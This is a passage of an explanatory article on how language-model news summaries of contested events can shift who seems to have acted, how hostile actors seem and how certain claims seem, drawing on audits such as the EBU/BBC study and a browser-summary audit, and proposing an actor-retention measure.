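# How language model summaries of contested events change who seems to have acted, how hostile they seem and how certain it is

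## How an accurate summary can change the account of an event

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of the news summaries people read. They condense an article inside a web browser, or draw on several articles to answer a question about current affairs. Any summary leaves out most of its source, and for most articles it matters little which details are kept. It matters more when the event is contested, meaning that the parties involved or the sources reporting it disagree about the actors, motives or facts. Changing a few words can then alter who seems to have acted, how hostile they seem and how certain the account seems, even if the summary contains no false statement.

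Take an invented news item:

> Officers fired rubber bullets at the crowd, hitting eleven people. Police said protesters had thrown bottles; two witnesses denied it.

A model might shorten it in any of these ways:

- the active summary: "Police fired rubber bullets at protesters, hitting eleven."
- the agentless summary: "Eleven people were hit by rubber bullets at a protest."
- the bottles summary: "Police fired after protesters threw bottles."

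The source supports both the active summary and the agentless one, assuming the crowd consisted of protesters, which the item implies but does not quite state. The two summaries differ in agency, which is how far a text presents a party as the one who acts and causes the outcome. The active summary makes the police the subject of the sentence, and readers first learn that they fired. The agentless summary uses an agentless passive, a passive clause that does not name the actor. Its readers learn that people got hurt but are not told who fired, though they may guess it was the police, who are usually the ones with rubber bullets.

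The bottles summary has a plainer fault, since it states a disputed claim as fact. Police said that protesters threw bottles, and two witnesses denied it, but the summary omits both "police said" and the denial. Most people will also read "after" as giving a reason and not only an order in time, so the police now seem to be responding to an attack. The summary leaves out the eleven people entirely.

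A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it. Attribution is what a text leads readers to believe about who acted, with what intent, and who is responsible. Journalists also use "attribution" for naming the person behind a claim, as in "police said". That practice is called claim sourcing here, because a text can source its claims perfectly and still lead readers to blame one side. Framing is selection, emphasis and wording that favour one interpretation of an event. Drift is a difference between source and summary in agency, hostility, intent or certainty. A single agentless sentence about a police shooting is drift and may be an accident of compression. Drift is systematic when it leans one way over many texts, as it would if a model wrote agentless sentences about police and active ones about protesters across thousands of articles.

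### Checking a summary sentence by sentence

A common way to test faithfulness at scale is to split each summary into parts and check them. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* for 41,331 summaries that three web browsers made from 13,777 American news articles, and published their instructions to the model that did the checking.

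The model first rewrites the summary as a list of sentences that each make sense alone. It strips out greetings and links, turns bullet points into full sentences, and replaces every "he" or "the incident" with the name of the person or event. The instructions tell it to preserve hedges and claim sourcing, so a "police said" in the summary has to survive this step. The model then compares each sentence with the article and chooses a label. "Supported" means that the article backs every fact in the sentence. "Contradicted" means that the article conflicts with at least one of them, and "unverifiable" that it neither confirms nor rules out at least one. If a sentence has both faults, it counts as contradicted. The score of a summary is

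accuracy = supported sentences ÷ all extracted sentences.

The average was 82.8%, with 2.5% of sentences contradicted and 14.7% unverifiable. When Xia and colleagues read a sample of the errors, they found mostly loose wording and added background that tended to be correct. The checker's labels matched human labels on 94% of 880 sentences. Two human annotators, working independently on 269 of those sentences, agreed with each other on 87%, a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

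The active summary of the rubber-bullet item would score 100%, because the source supports all three of its claims, that police fired, that they fired at protesters and that eleven people were hit. The agentless summary would also score 100%. The bottles summary should fail, because the source establishes only that police said protesters had thrown bottles. A careful checker would mark it "unverifiable", or perhaps "contradicted" because of the two witnesses, but a careless one might find the words "protesters had thrown bottles" in the article and pass it.

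Even a better checker would pass the agentless summary, because the check is whether the source supports each statement in the summary. If the source *D* entails a statement *s*, and *s* entails a weaker statement *s′*, then *D* also entails *s′*. For example, "Officers fired rubber bullets at the crowd, hitting eleven people" entails "Eleven people were hit by rubber bullets", so deleting the actor never makes a supported sentence unsupported. Deleting "police said" can, because "Police said that *p*" does not entail *p*, and a checker can flag the stronger claim. "Police may have fired" also passes, because it follows from "Police fired", though any reader would take it as a sign of doubt. Sentence checking can therefore catch overstatement, but it misses understatement, which makes up a good deal of drift.

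A reverse check would test whether every statement in the source has a counterpart in the summary. Nearly every summary would fail, because summaries are meant to leave things out. Deciding which omissions matter is a judgment about framing, so *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measures framing separately from factual accuracy.

### What audits of AI news answers have counted

Journalists who read a whole answer can notice more than a checker that examines one sentence at a time. One of the largest audits of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers. An issue counted as significant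 if it materially affected the answer; for accuracy, that meant an error that could materially mislead the reader.

| What the journalists judged | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Sourcing: do the cited sources support the claims? | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotes | 20% |
| Context: can a non-expert understand the answer without being misled? | 14% |
| Opinion and fact: is it clear which is which? | 6% |
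| Editorialising: does the answer add opinions and credit them to the broadcaster? | 6% (of the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content) |
| Any of these | 45% |

The 45% includes faults other than false statements. The largest category is sourcing, which includes missing links and links to the wrong page, faults that were heavily concentrated in Gemini. The 45% is also not directly comparable with the 82.8% accuracy of the browser summaries, because it counts whole answers, and one bad sentence is enough for an answer to be counted as faulty. The browsers also do poorly by that stricter count, with every sentence supported in only 12% to 42% of summaries, depending on the browser.

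The smaller rows of the table are more informative about contested events, and some of the cases behind them closely resemble the bottles summary. When Radio-Canada's journalists asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot replied that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. Copilot stated this as fact, although it was the White House's explanation and several economists had rejected it. The EBU's companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of such failures, includes a Perplexity answer on why Ukraine cannot join NATO. The answer mixed claims from opposing sides of the war in a way that, in the catalogue's words, "blurs who is asserting what".

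A summary can also distort an account by changing the order of events. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation following the exoneration of Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's evaluator called the sentence "materially unfair to Merseyside Police", presumably because it suggests that the force waited for the court to rule.

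Omission can mislead just as badly. ChatGPT told the Flemish broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, 219 events were recorded, but researchers had enough data to study only 29 in detail, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. Both of ChatGPT's numbers appear in the source, but omitting the 29 makes the share of studied events that climate change intensified look like 11% instead of 86%.

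These results are limited as evidence about drift. The journalists graded answers to questions, which often mixed several sources, so there was no single article to compare each answer with. They had no separate category for who seems to have acted, so an answer that hid an actor would have counted under context or accuracy, if anyone noticed. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, and the EBU suspects this is partly because some graded more strictly than others. The models are also old. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% in the six months between its first audit and this one. A newer British audit, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The fact-checking charity found many reliable answers, but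 also individual answers that left out caveats needed for accuracy, for instance when the rules differ between the four nations of the UK.

### Calibrated against what?

We can judge the agentless summary too weak, or the bottles summary too strong, only by comparing it with a standard. An attribution is calibrated if it is exactly as strong as a stated standard supports. At least three standards are available: the wording of the source, the judgments of readers, and the evidence about the event.

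The source's wording is the easiest standard to apply, because it requires only the source and the summary. The rubber-bullet item presents the officers' firing as fact and the bottle-throwing as a claim that some people deny. A summary calibrated to this wording would do the same. By this standard, the agentless summary is too weak about the police's role, and the bottles summary is too strong about the protesters' role. The active summary matches the source on who fired but omits the dispute over the bottles.

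The standard of readers' judgments compares what people conclude from the full item with what they conclude from the summary, because a text has no attributions apart from those people take from it, and people differ. In an invented example, 100 people read the full item and say who was mainly responsible for the injuries. Sixty name the police, 25 name the protesters, and 15 cannot tell. Another 100 read only the bottles summary, and the counts are 30, 55 and 15. The shift is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ × (30 + 30 + 0) = 30 points, which means that 30 readers in every 100 would have to change their answer to restore the original spread. Under this standard, a summary should preserve the whole spread. A summary that led all 100 readers to blame the police would match the majority view but erase the disagreement of the other 40. The weakness of this standard is that the result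 depends on who is asked, since police officers and regular demonstrators would probably start from different spreads.

Evidence about the event can correct both the text and its readers. If a video shows bottles in the air before the first shot, the model's summary, "Police fired after protesters threw bottles", was right about the order of events, even though it overstated its source. If the video shows no bottles, the original item was too generous to the police, because it gave their false claim the same weight as the accounts of two people who were correct. In the end, most readers would care most about whether a summary matches the event, but nobody can check this on the day, because decisive evidence about a contested event is usually missing.

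The standards mostly agree when the source is balanced and careful, but they conflict when it is slanted. Suppose the only source is a police statement: "Officers were forced to use rubber bullets after a violent mob pelted them with bottles." A summary that keeps "forced" and "violent mob" is well calibrated to the wording and would get a full score from a sentence checker. But if there were no bottles, it is badly wrong about the event. "Police fired rubber bullets at a crowd" would then be closer to the truth, even though it drifts far from the statement. Drift is therefore a measured difference, and whether it is also a fault depends on the standard. This matters in practice because browser summaries tend to soften the tone of their sources. Xia and colleagues see a possible benefit in that, but also a drawback, because tone conveys how urgent or important an event is, and a softened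 summary reflects the journalist's intent less well.

The EBU defines accuracy by two of these standards, known truth and the content of the cited source. It also wants an assistant to convey the level of certainty "that is warranted" about a statement. Attributing a claim to its source can often satisfy both standards. "Police said officers fired after a crowd threw bottles" reports the police statement accurately without asserting that anyone threw bottles. But attribution cannot supply the two witnesses the police did not quote or the eleven people their statement left out. A model with web access could find them in another report and add them. A checker that compared the summary with the police statement alone would mark the added sentences as unverifiable and give the better-informed summary a lower score.

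## Who appears to have acted

A reporter who knows that a police officer killed a man can word this in at least five ways. The examples in the table follow *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2024), a study of how American television news describes such killings.

| Construction | Example | What the reader learns about the killer |
|---|---|---|
| Active clause | A police officer killed a man. | It was a police officer |
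| Passive with "by" | A man was killed by a police officer. | The same, but at the end |
| Agentless passive | A man was killed. | Someone or something killed him |
| Nominalization (a verb turned into a noun) | a deadly officer-involved shooting | An officer had some part in it |
| Intransitive verb (one that takes no object) | A man died. | Nothing, not even that there was a killer |

Linguists call the party who acts the agent and the party on the receiving end the patient. An active clause puts the agent first. A passive clause makes the patient the subject and moves the agent into a phrase with "by", which writers can omit. In some kinds of prose they nearly always do. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), an analysis of research on generative AI in higher education, reports 800 passives, 780 of them without an agent. It acknowledges that its automatic rules count imprecisely.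 But when nearly all passives lack an agent, a missing agent is weak evidence that anyone meant to hide it, since the agent is often obvious or unknown.

Nominalization, or turning a verb into a noun, can hide both who acted and what was acted on, because a noun needs neither a subject nor an object. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists ways to slant a text, including writing "The destruction occurred" instead of "The army destroyed it". The phrase "officer-involved shooting" mentions an officer but leaves open whether the officer fired or was hit, and whether anybody died. The verb "die" has no grammatical place for a killer, so "The officer died the man" is ungrammatical.

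Real texts mix these constructions. In 2021 Los Angeles police killed Daniel Elena Lopez and, with a bullet that went through a wall, 14-year-old Valentina Orellana-Peralta. In the department's tweet about the incident, which Moreno-Medina and colleagues reproduce at the start of their study, officers are the subject of "contacted", "searched" and "found", but never of "shot". An officer-involved shooting "occurred", a round "penetrated a wall", and the girl "was struck by gunfire". Checking each clause against a full report of the incident would probably reveal no errors.

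### What the wording does to blame

Moreno-Medina and colleagues tested whether television news words police killings differently from other killings. They matched the captions of American news broadcasts from 2013 to 2019 to 5,759 fatal police shootings and 7,943 gun homicides by civilians. They kept only homicide stories that named a suspect, because a reporter who doesn't know who fired has little choice but to leave the shooter out. Of the stories about police killings, 35.6% used at least one of the four indirect constructions, compared with 28.8% of the stories about other homicides. The gap was larger in opening sentences, at about 12 percentage points. The gap remained when the researchers compared reports from the same station, gave every victim equal weight or left out domestic violence. Newspapers showed much the same pattern, except that they used nominalizations more often for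 killings by civilians.

The gap was about twice as large when the dead person was unarmed as when police said there had been a weapon. Police statements are a more likely explanation than the politics of the local audience or the ownership of the station, neither of which seemed to account for it. Across official reports on shootings from six police departments, the more indirect the report, the more indirect the television coverage of the same incident tended to be. This correlation does not prove that the reports shaped the coverage, but a model that keeps the coverage's wording in a summary may be repeating a choice made by the police, who have the most to lose from a direct account.

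In March 2022, the same researchers tested whether the choice affects readers. They gave 2,402 American adults a short story about a real police killing, with the identifying details removed. One version used the active voice and another used the passive with "by". In the third, the man "was killed in an officer-involved shooting", and in the fourth he "died" in one. Some readers in each group also read that the man "was reportedly armed".

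The plain passive made no significant difference. The two versions without an explicit agent lowered the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, a fall of 13%. They also reduced support for departmental penalties by 7% and for legal penalties by 8%. Telling readers about the weapon, a material fact about the case, also lowered the officer's perceived responsibility by 9 points, but it reduced support for penalties much more, by 19% and 22%.

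Every version of the story mentioned an officer, because readers told only that a "man was killed" could not have known the police were involved. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how judgments change when a text obscures an actor's role, but we can only guess how far they move when a summary omits the actor entirely, as the agentless rubber-bullet summary does. The versions without a grammatical agent also contained a nominalization, so the 9 points reflect the combined effect of both.

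At the end, participants had to retell the story from memory in their own words, which is close to summarizing. Among those who had read the active version, 92% wrote that the officer had killed or shot someone. The figure hardly changed for "killed by" or for "killed in an officer-involved shooting", but it was 16 points lower for "died". The intransitive verb seems to have left some readers unaware of who did the killing, whereas readers of "killed in an officer-involved shooting" mostly understood what had happened. If they blamed the officer less, it was probably because the wording made the same fact feel different.

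Readers also copied the grammar when they retold the event in writing a few minutes later. People who had read the passive version used the active voice 14 points less often than those who had read the active version. The gap was 27 points after "killed in an officer-involved shooting" and 35 after "died".

Wording can also move blame onto the person harmed. Niemi and Young (2016), in *When and Why We See Victims as Responsible*, gave 343 participants descriptions of rape in which either the victim or the perpetrator was the subject of most sentences. Their newspaper article *Who Blames the Victim?* (2016) gives the examples "Lisa was forced by Dan" and "Dan forced Lisa", which both name Dan and describe the same act. Participants blamed the victim less when the perpetrator was usually the subject. People who put more weight on loyalty, obedience to authority and purity also blamed victims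 more, even after the researchers controlled for their politics.

This result is slightly at odds with the police experiment, where the plain passive also made the victim the subject but had no clear effect. One study asked about the victim and the other about the officer, and the crimes were very different, so both results may well be right. For summaries, the safer inference is that obscuring an actor changes blame more reliably than moving the actor to the end of the sentence.

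### Following an actor from source to summary

Some researchers use simple counts. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) measures the share of a text's sentences that are passive. Langen (2022), in *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court*, counted how often American appellate judges made the victim the grammatical subject. Neither count would show which actor a summary had left out. The passive count would not even show that an actor was missing, because it treats "killed by police" the same as "killed", which omits the actor.

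To measure drift in agency, one has to follow each act from the source into the summary. Take an invented report and a summary of it:

> **Source:** Rebel fighters attacked a checkpoint at dawn and killed two soldiers. The army then shelled a nearby village, killing nine residents and wounding a teacher.
>
> **Summary:** Rebel fighters attacked a checkpoint, killing two soldiers. Nine residents died when shells hit a nearby village.

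The work goes in five steps.

1. Link all the words that refer to the same party. Here "it" in the source is the army. Programs for this task are called coreference resolvers.
2. Find out, for every verb, who does it and to whom. This is semantic role labelling. A good labeller gives "The army killed nine residents" and "Nine residents were killed by the army" the same roles, with the army as agent and the residents as patient.
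3. Match each harmful act in the source to its counterpart in the summary. Because the verb may change, the match has to rest mainly on the target and the harm: "killed nine residents" goes with "nine residents died".
4. Record whether the summary still names the actor.
5. Score the verb for how much power and agency it gives each party.

Moreno-Medina and colleagues automated the first two steps for their television captions, using a list of verbs such as "kill", "shoot" and "die", and kept the sentences in which the patient was the victim of the incident. For the invented pair, the first four steps give this:

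| Act in the source | Actor | Target | In the summary | Actor still named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attacked | rebels | checkpoint | "attacked" | yes |
| killed | rebels | two soldiers | "killing" | yes |
| shelled | army | village | "shells hit" | no |
| killed | army | nine residents | "died" | no |
| wounded | army | teacher | missing | does not count |

Actor retention is the share of acts with a named actor in the source that still name the actor in the summary. The teacher does not count because the summary drops the whole act, which is a matter of selection and needs its own measure. For each party, then,

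actor retention = acts in the summary that still name the party as actor ÷ all acts in the summary for which the source names that party.

The rebels are named for both of their acts and the army for neither of its two, but two acts per party are too few to support a conclusion. Suppose that a larger set of summaries describes 40 acts by each party, and still names party A for 36 of its acts and party B for 28. Retention is then 90% for A and 70% for B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The sample is still small, so the usual 95% interval for the gap is wide, from about 3 to 37 points. That interval also assumes that the acts are independent, and several acts from one article are not.

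Since the acts are harmful, party B benefits from the gap. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* likewise lists hiding the agent of a negative action as a way of favouring that agent. If the acts were rescues or peace offers, B would lose credit instead. A measure that pools harmful and helpful acts can therefore show no gap even when a summary hides one party's attacks and the other party's rescues.

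Retention also misses changes of verb. If "The army shelled a village" became "The army operated near a village", the army would still be named, but readers would no longer learn that it attacked. Connotation frames, which list what verbs imply about their subjects and objects, are meant to capture such changes. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, used a list of more than 1,700 verbs. It gives each party +1, 0 or −1 for power (who has control), agency (who takes the initiative) and sentiment. In "Jack trapped Alice", Jack gets more power and agency than Alice. To compare a summary with its source, one would average each party's scores in each text and subtract.

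The averages cannot replace retention, because an actor gets no score in a sentence that doesn't mention it. A summary could omit the army from the descriptions of half its attacks, keep the other descriptions word for word, and leave the army's average unchanged.

### How the count can go wrong

Some apparent deletions are harmless. In "The army shelled a village. Nine residents were killed", the second sentence has no agent, but hardly any reader will wonder who killed them. A program that checks one sentence at a time will still count the actor as deleted. Checking the neighbouring sentences as well would fix this, but it could credit the summary with naming an actor whom readers don't connect to the event. If the army appears three sentences earlier and the rebels in between, readers may blame the rebels for the deaths. It seems best to publish both a strict count, based on single sentences,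 and a lenient one that includes their neighbours.

It is also unclear how specific a term must be to count as naming the actor. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tests models that sort reports of violence in West Africa into categories. It replaced "military" with "security forces" or "authorities" to see whether the models' answers changed. A summarizer can make the same substitutions. "Security forces" still refers to the state, though it could mean the police. "Armed men" doesn't identify anyone in particular, so it would be hard to defend counting it as a named actor.

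Labelling programs make mistakes as well. "By" introduces an agent in "killed by soldiers" but a time in "killed by noon". In the invented summary, a labeller may well mark "shells" as the agent of "hit", although shells are not a party to the conflict. Suppose that, for both parties, the program misses 5% of the actors who are present and wrongly reports an actor in 5% of the cases where there is none. Then 90% and 70% become 86% and 68%, and the gap shrinks only from 20 points to 18. Errors that affect one party more than the other are more dangerous because they can create a gap where none exists. That might happen if most reports about one side used long sentences that confuse the program.

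The hardest problem is compression. Shortening a text costs some actors their mention, and it can cost one party more than the other even if the model pays no attention to who they are. Suppose a model keeps 95% of the actors who are subjects of active clauses in the source, but only 45% of those in a phrase with "by". Suppose also that the source puts 36 of party A's acts in the active voice and 4 in the passive with "by", and splits party B's acts 20 and 20. On average the summaries will then name A for

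0.95 × 36 + 0.45 × 4 = 36 acts,

and B for

0.95 × 20 + 0.45 × 20 = 28 acts.

That accounts for the whole gap between 90% and 70%, and the model has applied the same rule to both parties. This is still drift, and it gives readers a lopsided account. But it comes from the source's grammar, which the model has exaggerated, so training the model to be fairer to party A would not fix it.

Comparing only acts with the same construction in the source would reveal the cause, because both parties would then have the same retention rate, 95% or 45% depending on the construction. Swapping the parties' names in the source and summarizing it again would also reveal it, because the deletions would still occur in the "by" phrases, whichever party they named. Human-written summaries of the same length would show how many actors are lost just from shortening the text.

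### What researchers have measured so far

No large audit appears to have measured how often model summaries omit an actor, or whether they omit one party more often than another. The closest measurements come from human-written texts or from models doing other tasks.

Kaur and Arora (2025), in *Beyond the Battlefield*, collected about 22,000 English-language articles on the war in Gaza, published between October 2023 and February 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain and the Middle East. They excluded Israeli and Palestinian outlets. They used a program trained on FrameNet, a database of event types and the roles that belong to them, to identify the "assailant" and the "victim" wherever a text described an attack. Terms for Hamas filled the assailant role more often than terms for Israel in American and British coverage, and less often in Middle Eastern coverage. They found a similar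 split when they used a language model to look for victimizing language in a sample of 9,000 articles. Middle Eastern outlets mostly portrayed Palestinians as the victims, while Western outlets mostly portrayed the Jewish community, Israeli citizens and hostages as the victims.

These counts reflect both which attacks a newsroom covers and how it words them. An outlet that writes mainly about the attack of 7 October will name Hamas as the assailant in plain active sentences. The study therefore cannot show that anyone hid an actor, but it does show how much the assailants named depend on the source. A chatbot that summarized only one region's press, with an actor retention of 100%, would reproduce that region's list of assailants.

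The Wikipedia study by Xia and Gomez-Zara comes closer to holding the event constant. They applied connotation frames to 16,058 articles about 2,542 battles in 20 languages and compared the scores of each edition's own side and the enemy within each battle. They translated all the articles into English so that they could use one verb list, and translated the English articles into Spanish and back so that every text had been translated. The English edition gave its own side more agency than the enemy. The Japanese and Hebrew editions gave theirs more power and agency, and the Russian edition was also more positive about its own side. The Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions gave their own side less power and agency than the enemy. The other 13 editions showed no significant difference.

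Much of the difference between languages in the power gap reflects who won. Across the 20 languages, the rank correlation between the share of battles won and the gap in power was 0.95. An even-handed account of a one-sided battle will still have uneven scores, because victors capture towns and losers retreat from them. Some differences between languages remained after Xia and Gomez-Zara allowed for the result of each battle. The power gap in favour of an edition's own side was 0.34 larger in Japanese articles than in English ones, and 0.26 smaller in Arabic ones, on a scale where a single score runs from −1 to +1. An edition's accounts of wars in which its speakers had no part were much like those in other editions.

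In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to predict prices on 111 prediction markets, where people bet on events in the war in Ukraine. They then searched 444 of the models' explanations for verbs within 80 characters of each country's name. "Capture" appeared 143 times near Russia and 16 times near Ukraine, and "advance into" appeared 77 times near Russia and never near Ukraine. "Hold" appeared only twice near Russia and three times near Ukraine.

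A verb's nearness to a country's name does not show that the country performed the action. "Russia advanced into the town" and "Ukraine stopped Russia before it could advance into the town" both put the verb close to "Russia", but in the second sentence Ukraine prevents the advance. Khandoga and colleagues checked their matches by hand and offer the counts only to illustrate their main results, which concern the accuracy of the forecasts. Semantic role labelling would distinguish the two sentences, but it would not show whether the imbalance is a distortion. Many of the questions were about whether Russia would take a particular town, so a fair answer would also mention Russian advances more often than Ukrainian ones. Showing that the models added to the imbalance would require the same count for the news articles they had read.

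A more basic worry is that models might lose track of who did what to whom. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by examining the internal representations of sentences in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. It compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with two variants. "The author was saved by the lawyer" describes the same event in another form, while "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the form but reverses the roles. In all four models, the original was closer to the reversed sentence than to the one describing the same event. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the sentences describing the same event to be more similar.

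In a second experiment, which used 1,200 sentences in a dozen structures, the models' hidden units, the numbers that make up a representation, showed little trace of the roles. But some of BERT's attention heads, which relate words to one another, tracked the roles well whatever the structure. The information was therefore available but had less influence than sentence form.

I would not conclude much about current summarizers from this. All four models are old and small, and Denning and colleagues chose models trained only to predict words, without the later training that chatbots get. Similarity between representations also doesn't show that a finished text would contain an error. A summary that swapped attacker and victim would be plainly false, so an ordinary sentence check should catch it. Such checks can miss deletions, but a model can make those without confusing the roles.

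Researchers studying summaries have so far offered definitions of the problem. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, discuss a news summarizer that writes "He then died in an officer-involved shooting" instead of "police officers shot and killed him". They adapted this illustration from research on journalism and don't report how often any real system produces such wording. They raise the possibility that models trained on news will learn to write this way.

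Under their definition, an investigator must state what information the summary should reflect and what a better summary would look like. Both requirements are useful for counting the actors that summaries leave out. If the article doesn't identify who fired, nobody can fault the summary for omitting it. The investigator must also identify a past pattern that the omission would repeat, such as the media playing down police violence. Drift can occur without such a pattern, so an audit of it could include parties whom journalists have never treated unfairly.

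*The Grammar of Asymmetric Visibility* (Startari, 2026) proposes two indicators for what AI systems write about conflicts. The Agency-Preservation Rate is the share of clauses about a conflict in which a party still appears able to act, decide or bear responsibility. The Asymmetric Visibility Index compares that share between "dominant-power" and "subordinated" actors. Startari is concerned that a population can appear constantly in such texts as victims or a threat, but hardly ever as people who decide anything.

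The concern is reasonable, but the index would be difficult to use on a contested event. Someone must first decide which party is dominant, and the parties may disagree about that. A single edit can also push the index both up and down. The index rises when dominant actors are the active subjects and the others are passive victims, and it also rises when a text obscures the dominant side's responsibility for violence. Changing "The army shelled the village, killing nine residents" to "Nine residents died in shelling" would remove the army as active subject, which lowers the index, and obscure its responsibility, which raises it. The index could therefore move either way, while actor retention for harmful acts would fall.

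## How hostile and how deliberate the actors seem

A summary can name every actor and still change what readers think those actors wanted. Take two invented sentences about a protest:

- the angry sentence: "In a disgraceful blunder, panicking officers mistook a firework for a gunshot and fired rubber bullets into a terrified crowd."
- the calm sentence: "Officers waited until the crowd had reached the locked gate and then fired rubber bullets, as they had agreed that morning."

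A program that scores emotion would rate the first sentence as much angrier, even though that sentence describes a mistake and the calm one describes a planned attack on people who had nowhere to go.

Studies of tone often merge three properties that differ here. Anger is the emotion in a text's wording. Stance is whether the text favours or opposes a party, and both sentences are unfavourable to the police. Ascribed intent is what the text states or implies a party was trying to do. It probably matters most for perceived hostility, which is how far readers think a party meant harm or bore ill will.

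One or two words can change how hostile or deliberate an actor seems. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* adds "in self-defense" to the report "Military forces shot at protesters in Bamenda", and puts "Unprovoked" in front of a report that an armed group killed a bike rider. It compares these edits with harmless ones, such as adding "on Tuesday". A summary that dropped "in self-defense" would make the soldiers look like aggressors but would hardly change the text's emotion score.

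Researchers have good evidence about anger in summaries, some about stance and very little about intent.

### What the browser audit measured

The largest source on tone is the browser audit by Xia and colleagues. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets (five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning), published between January 2024 and June 2025. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and requested the browser's default summary. They kept the 13,777 articles for which all three browsers gave a usable summary, excluding videos and very short items. Breitbart and ZeroHedge are missing because the browsers repeatedly declined to summarize their pages, so the audit leaves out some very partisan news.

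GPT-5.2 rated the anger and fear in each article and summary as absent, moderate or strong. Its instructions defined anger as expressions of "frustration, irritation, or rage" and fear as expressions of "anxiety, apprehension, or dread". Anger counted as reduced whenever the summary's rating was lower than the article's, even if it only fell from strong to moderate. GPT-5.2 also rated each text's stance toward Democrats and toward Republicans as negative, neutral or positive. A smaller program, trained on more than six million Facebook posts by news outlets, classified each text as negative or not. It treated insults, sarcasm and strongly critical wording as negative, along with negative emotion.

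To check the labels, two people annotated 25 articles and their 75 summaries. They agreed with each other on anger in 88% of the texts (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, on the same scale as Cohen's kappa) and on fear in 83%. GPT-5.2 matched one of them on anger in 80% of the texts and on fear in 74%. The negativity program matched in 85%.

With a sample of only 100 texts, the 80% for anger has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and more if an article and its summaries tend to produce the same errors. GPT-5.2's F1 score for anger was also only 0.53. F1 penalizes both missed and false labels, and here it weighted the three levels equally. Strong anger is rare, at 6% of articles and less than 2% of summaries, so a few errors on it would lower the score. The labels probably separate angry texts from calm ones better than they distinguish levels of anger.

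### Less anger, but not always less fear

| Result | Edge | Comet | Chrome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences the article supports | 88.3% | 83.4% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Angry articles whose summary is less angry | 73% | 42% | 53% | 56.1% |
| Negative articles whose summary is not negative | 36% | 31% | 37% | 34.8% |
| Fearful articles whose summary is less fearful | 27% | 17% | 20% | 21.2% |
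| Articles without fear whose summary has some | 6% | 14% | 15% | 11.7% |
| Pro-Republican articles whose summary is more neutral | 53% | 31% | 40% | 41.2% |
| Anti-Republican articles whose summary is more neutral | 24% | 20% | 24% | 22.6% |

The browsers' summaries reduced anger for 56.1% of angry articles and introduced it for only 2.3% of the others. They reduced negativity for 34.8% of negative articles and introduced it for 8.8% of the others. Random labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result for anger, because they would also have made many summaries of calm articles appear angry. Overall, 60% of the articles contained anger, compared with 41% of Comet's summaries, 33% of Chrome's and 20% of Edge's.

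Length may explain part of the drop. A long article has more room than a short summary for one irritated quotation, and GPT-5.2 could give the lowest rating only to text in which it detected no anger. In the audit's statistical analysis, summaries of longer articles were more likely to lose anger and fear, which fits this explanation. The audit did not compare these summaries with human-written ones of the same length.

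The pattern for fear was different. On immigration, the Middle East and crime, topics that include many contested events, summaries introduced fear slightly more often than they reduced it. For immigration, 22% of articles without fear had summaries that added it, while 17% of fearful articles had less fearful summaries. The differences on these three topics were not statistically significant, but they contrast with coverage of Donald Trump's legal cases, where the corresponding rates were 10% and 37%.

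Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that had no fear in the original but some in all three summaries. The summaries had usually turned long, hedged passages into short, explicit claims. For example, the summaries of one nuanced article about a contested Democratic primary used words such as "flashpoint" and "tension". Xia and colleagues also read 159 neutral articles with negative summaries, and found that the summaries kept the criticism but dropped most of the mitigating context. In both groups, the summaries selected facts from the article in a skewed way rather than inventing them. A summary can therefore remove a writer's irritation and still make the events sound more threatening.

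Edge removed the most anger and was also the most accurate of the three browsers. Accuracy errors also matter for contested events. Of the 880 hand-checked sentences, 163 were contradicted or unverifiable, but only nine of those contained a made-up claim. The largest group, 51 sentences, credited a statement or action to the wrong person. In one case, a single rights advocate had said that about 200 immigration agents would begin sweeps in Chicago before dawn, but the summary credited local officials too. Such an error can make one side's accusation look confirmed by the authorities.

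### Why praise of Republicans faded more often

The browsers changed the stance of articles less evenly than the anger in them. Their summaries were more neutral than the original for 41.2% of the 835 pro-Republican articles but only 22.6% of the 4,203 anti-Republican ones. The shares were almost equal for Democrats, at 34.9% of pro-Democratic articles and 33.3% of anti-Democratic ones.

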